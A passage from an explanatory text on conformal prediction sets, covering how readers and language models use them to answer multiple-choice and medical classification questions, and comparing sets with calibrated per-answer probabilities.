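Extra wrong answers only take up an expert's time, but they make a reader who guesses from the set less accurate. Real readers are somewhere in between, and even experts may find implausible answers in coverage sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels that several experts considered possible for each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

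### When a language model reads the set

A language model can also use a prediction set. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with 15 options, then removed wrong options one at a time at random. Accuracy rose almost steadily as the number of wrong options fell.

In practice, nobody knows which options are wrong, so the method uses a conformal set with 95% coverage. It deletes every option outside the set, assigns new letters to the rest and asks the model again. If the set is empty, has one member or includes every option, the method keeps the model's original answer.

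Deleting the right option makes an error certain, so the method improves accuracy only if the shorter list helps enough to make up for this. For questions with k options left, let rₖ be their share of all questions, ρₖ the share of them that still include the right option, and f(k) the model's accuracy when it is there. Accuracy after the second attempt is

r₁ρ₁f(1) + r₂ρ₂f(2) + … + rₘρₘf(m),

where m is the original number of options. For example, if the right option survives on 95% of questions and the model then picks it 80% of the time, accuracy is 76%. The method has helped only if the model was originally right on less than 76% of questions.

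The gain depended heavily on how many options the set removed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on questions with 15 options, using the model's own probabilities as scores:

| Task | Average set size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1.97 | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Exam questions | 7.69 | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 10.61 | 37.2% | 37.2% |

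Vishwakarma and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on these three tasks, with 4, 10 or 15 options. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 combinations. Nine of these gains were significant, none of them with four options. They also trained a small network to produce scores that give smaller sets. With these scores, accuracy rose in 24 combinations, and the largest gain increased from 6.4 to 7.2 percentage points.

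A limit on wrong options could shorten the list further, but it would also delete the right option more often. The formula above shows what such a method would have to achieve, but Vishwakarma and colleagues tested only coverage sets.

### A set or a confidence for each answer

A system could show each answer with its probability of being right instead of showing a set. Hullman and colleagues explain why this can be more useful. Suppose a doctor considers a missed melanoma nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The doctor should refer the patient if the probability of melanoma is above 10%. A set containing melanoma and psoriasis doesn't show whether that probability is 6% or 60%.

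This argument depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. Language models' raw probabilities are often not calibrated, as was the case on Mariya's medical exam questions. Correcting the probabilities of many possible answers together can take an impractical amount of data. Even a calibrated probability is an average over cases the model does not distinguish, so a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to disagree with it.

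A conformal set keeps its guarantee even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that this can make the sets too large to be useful. A set directs a busy reader's attention to a few possibilities. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used it this way, while others formed their own opinion first and then checked whether the set contained it.

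Coverage sets especially suit cautious readers. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Shayan Kiyani and others about a reader who knows only the set and wants the best worst-case outcome. If coverage is at least 50%, the best strategy is to treat the set's members as the only possibilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set contains eczema and melanoma, that means a referral. The same strategy would be dangerous with a list that limits wrong answers, because the list might contain only eczema if the model's confidence in melanoma was too low to include it.

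The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence about which of the two forms to choose. People did better with one or ten answers and the model's confidences than with a set when the altered photographs were easy, but better with the set when they were hard and the confidences were unreliable. The displays also differed in how many answers they showed, so the confidences may not explain the whole difference in performance.

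A system can also show calibrated probabilities with the answer set. The probabilities would let the reader estimate the number of wrong answers in a particular set, while the count limit would guarantee a limit on the average across all sets. Neither of the two 2024 trials tested this combination. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's ranking and scores, while Zhang and colleagues sorted the set by confidence but didn't show the numbers.
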